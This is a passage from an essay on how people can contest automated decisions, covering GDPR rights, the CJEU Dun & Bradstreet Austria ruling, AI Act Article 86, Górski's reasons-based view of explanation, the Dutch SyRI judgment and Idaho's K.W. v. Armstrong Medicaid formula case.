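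Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of evidence with a proof that, given ideal models, extra information never raises the expected number of wrong decisions, but this holds for a threshold of 50%. A bank that requires 70% considers a bad loan worse than a missed good one. With more information, it may make more mistakes in total, but they would be less serious by its own standards, so the case for listening to the applicant still holds.

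All three kinds of evidence bear on whether the bank's decision serves its own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside challenges to those aims and to the threshold, though they agree that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds. Their account therefore doesn't cover challenges to the choice of what the model predicts. The invented hospital, for example, offered extra care to patients with high predicted costs and turned away Patient A, who had four chronic conditions. Her data were correct, and many good models of cost would have made the same prediction about her. If the hospital has said that it wants to help the sickest patients, she can present her medical records as overruling evidence and perhaps get a place, but the formula will still rank everybody else by cost. If the hospital has said that it wants to save money, she can't use her records as overruling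 evidence.

### Rights to explanation and challenge in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some of the tools that these philosophers describe. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in its non-binding preamble, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to one.

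The EU's Court of Justice gave an answer in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done its duty, although the firm had told her nothing new.

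According to the Court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, but giving her an algorithm is not enough. If the firm claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides what she may see. National law can't contain a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure.

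This would help someone in Aisha's position, who needs to know what is on file, but it would help Behm less because an employer could still choose which variations to mention. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to test alternative inputs, submit new facts and learn how far equally good models disagree. The right to give one's point of view supports the claim about new facts fairly directly, but the claim about disagreement between models is a bolder reading that courts would have to adopt.

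Article 22 is also limited to decisions based "solely" on automation. The Court interpreted Article 22 broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further and covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. It lets people demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it gives them no right to contest the decision. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that consumer credit falls under the Consumer Credit Directive instead.

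### Reasons instead of mechanisms

Górski thinks lawyers have misread all these rights by treating "explanation" as a technical term. In experiments Górski cites, lawyers who saw the output of methods like LIME and SHAP were unsure what to do with it. A bank may satisfy a regulator by sending a customer a list of weights she can't use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

Like Babic and colleagues, Górski models explanations on the reasons a judge gives for a verdict. Górski wants banks to set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the decision. European guidelines that Górski cites would also have the bank explain why it considers each category of data relevant. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by pointing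 to a credit agency either.

Under this standard a bank would have to defend a link between its data and the applicant's creditworthiness, which a list of weights doesn't do. But a fluent letter can make a bad decision seem justified. Górski suggests that language models could draft these letters, but acknowledges that they sometimes invent facts. As with the transplant algorithm that marked down drivers of red sports cars, people need some technical evidence to check the official reasons against. Each letter also explains only one applicant's refusal. If the bank gives a weak reason for using her postcode, she may win her loan, but the model will still use everyone else's postcode.

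### A Dutch court strikes down SyRI

People have sometimes managed to challenge a whole system. One example was SyRI (System Risk Indication), which Dutch authorities used to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined records from different public bodies, on subjects such as work, housing, debts and benefits, and flagged people for investigation. The authorities used it on whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones, and did not notify the people it flagged.

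A group of civil rights organisations sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Because the organisations challenged the law itself, they did not have to find somebody whom SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been hard when people didn't know they had been flagged.

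The government refused to reveal SyRI's risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check the government's account of how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants. The court decided the case on proportionality, a legal test that required the state to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting privacy. It held that SyRI failed this test because the system was so intrusive and so hard to verify.

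The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended for everyone. But the court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. The court might have allowed a more open system with better safeguards. Amsterdam's Smart Check had many of those safeguards, but the Participation Council still objected to profiling every applicant, an objection the SyRI judgment doesn't settle.

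### Idaho's formula for disability care

In 2011 the US state of Idaho cut assistance for many adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A formula calculated each person's budget. When recipients asked why their budgets had fallen, the state called the reasons "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties organisation that helped represent them in court.

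The recipients first won better explanations. The state had sent them notices listing factors that might have affected their budgets. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes the judge, Lynn Winmill, who found that the notices did not show which factors had affected each person. People could not effectively challenge a cut without this information, so the notices denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. Winmill also let the case proceed on behalf of everyone in the programme and halted the cuts. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance* (2014) estimates that halting them restored more than $16 million across the state. The state also had to make its formulas public.

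A clear notice would have let each recipient dispute one budget, while the formula and information about its data let experts examine the whole method. According to the ACLU, the state had thrown out two thirds of its records before building the formula because they contained errors or entries that made no sense. The state's own tests had found disproportionate results in different parts of Idaho that nobody could explain, and the recipients' experts found basic statistical flaws in the formula's structure. This is the winning side's account, but the court agreed that the result was unlawful. In March 2016, Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho struck down the formula in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* quotes the finding that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their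 property rights".

So disclosure was necessary in Idaho but not enough to win the case. The argument that the formula was unreliable depended on comparing it with the records it was based on and the budgets it produced.

The recipients also got further than most people who contest a system, because the 2016 settlement required the state to develop a replacement with input from them and their families. Progress has been slow. In 2023 the state wanted to use an assessment tool whose publisher doesn't let Medicaid recipients read its manual. A judge ruled that keeping the manual from them throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic" (ACLU of Idaho, 2023). In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an official who helps carry out its orders, to speed up the work. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho still had no fair new system.

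### What a route for contesting the purpose would need

Neither court had to decide whether the government was asking the right question. To see what such a challenge would require, suppose a patients' group wants to contest the use of costs to choose patients for extra care.

The group would need to know that the hospital predicts costs, and why. It could learn this from an impact assessment if the hospital had to publish one. The group would also need permission, as the Dutch organisations had, to bring the case without a patient whom the hospital had wrongly turned away, because patients who never hear about a programme don't appeal against their exclusion from it.

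A campaign group would also need data. Obermeyer's team could show that costs were a poor measure of need only because it had medical records to compare with the scores. A hospital could reasonably refuse to give such records to a campaign group, but it could give them to an independent expert under a duty of confidentiality. The Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets, in which a court or regulator sees everything and decides what the group may see, would also work here.

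The reviewer would need a standard. One possibility is that patients with the same score should be about equally ill, and that the hospital must justify its target if the challengers produce credible evidence that such patients aren't. Huang and Grote's lower standard, a serious possibility of error, would suit this first step. The hospital would not have to defend its model against every complaint, and the challengers would not have to prove their whole case before seeing the data.

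If the group won, the remedy would have to reach patients who had never complained. The hospital might have to stop using the scores, choose another target and reconsider everyone it had passed over. It would also need a temporary way to allocate places, because people in Idaho have waited years for a replacement, and sick patients can't wait that long.

A court could handle most of this, since whether costs measure illness equally well for different patients is a factual question. It is less suited to deciding which patients the programme should put first. The reviewer should be able to send that choice back to people who answer to the public, who would have to hear from patients and decide by a deadline. Amsterdam's Participation Council had no power to send a choice back in this way when it advised the city to stop Smart Check in March 2022. If its objection had forced a vote, the city's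 elected members would have debated the plan well before the pilot.
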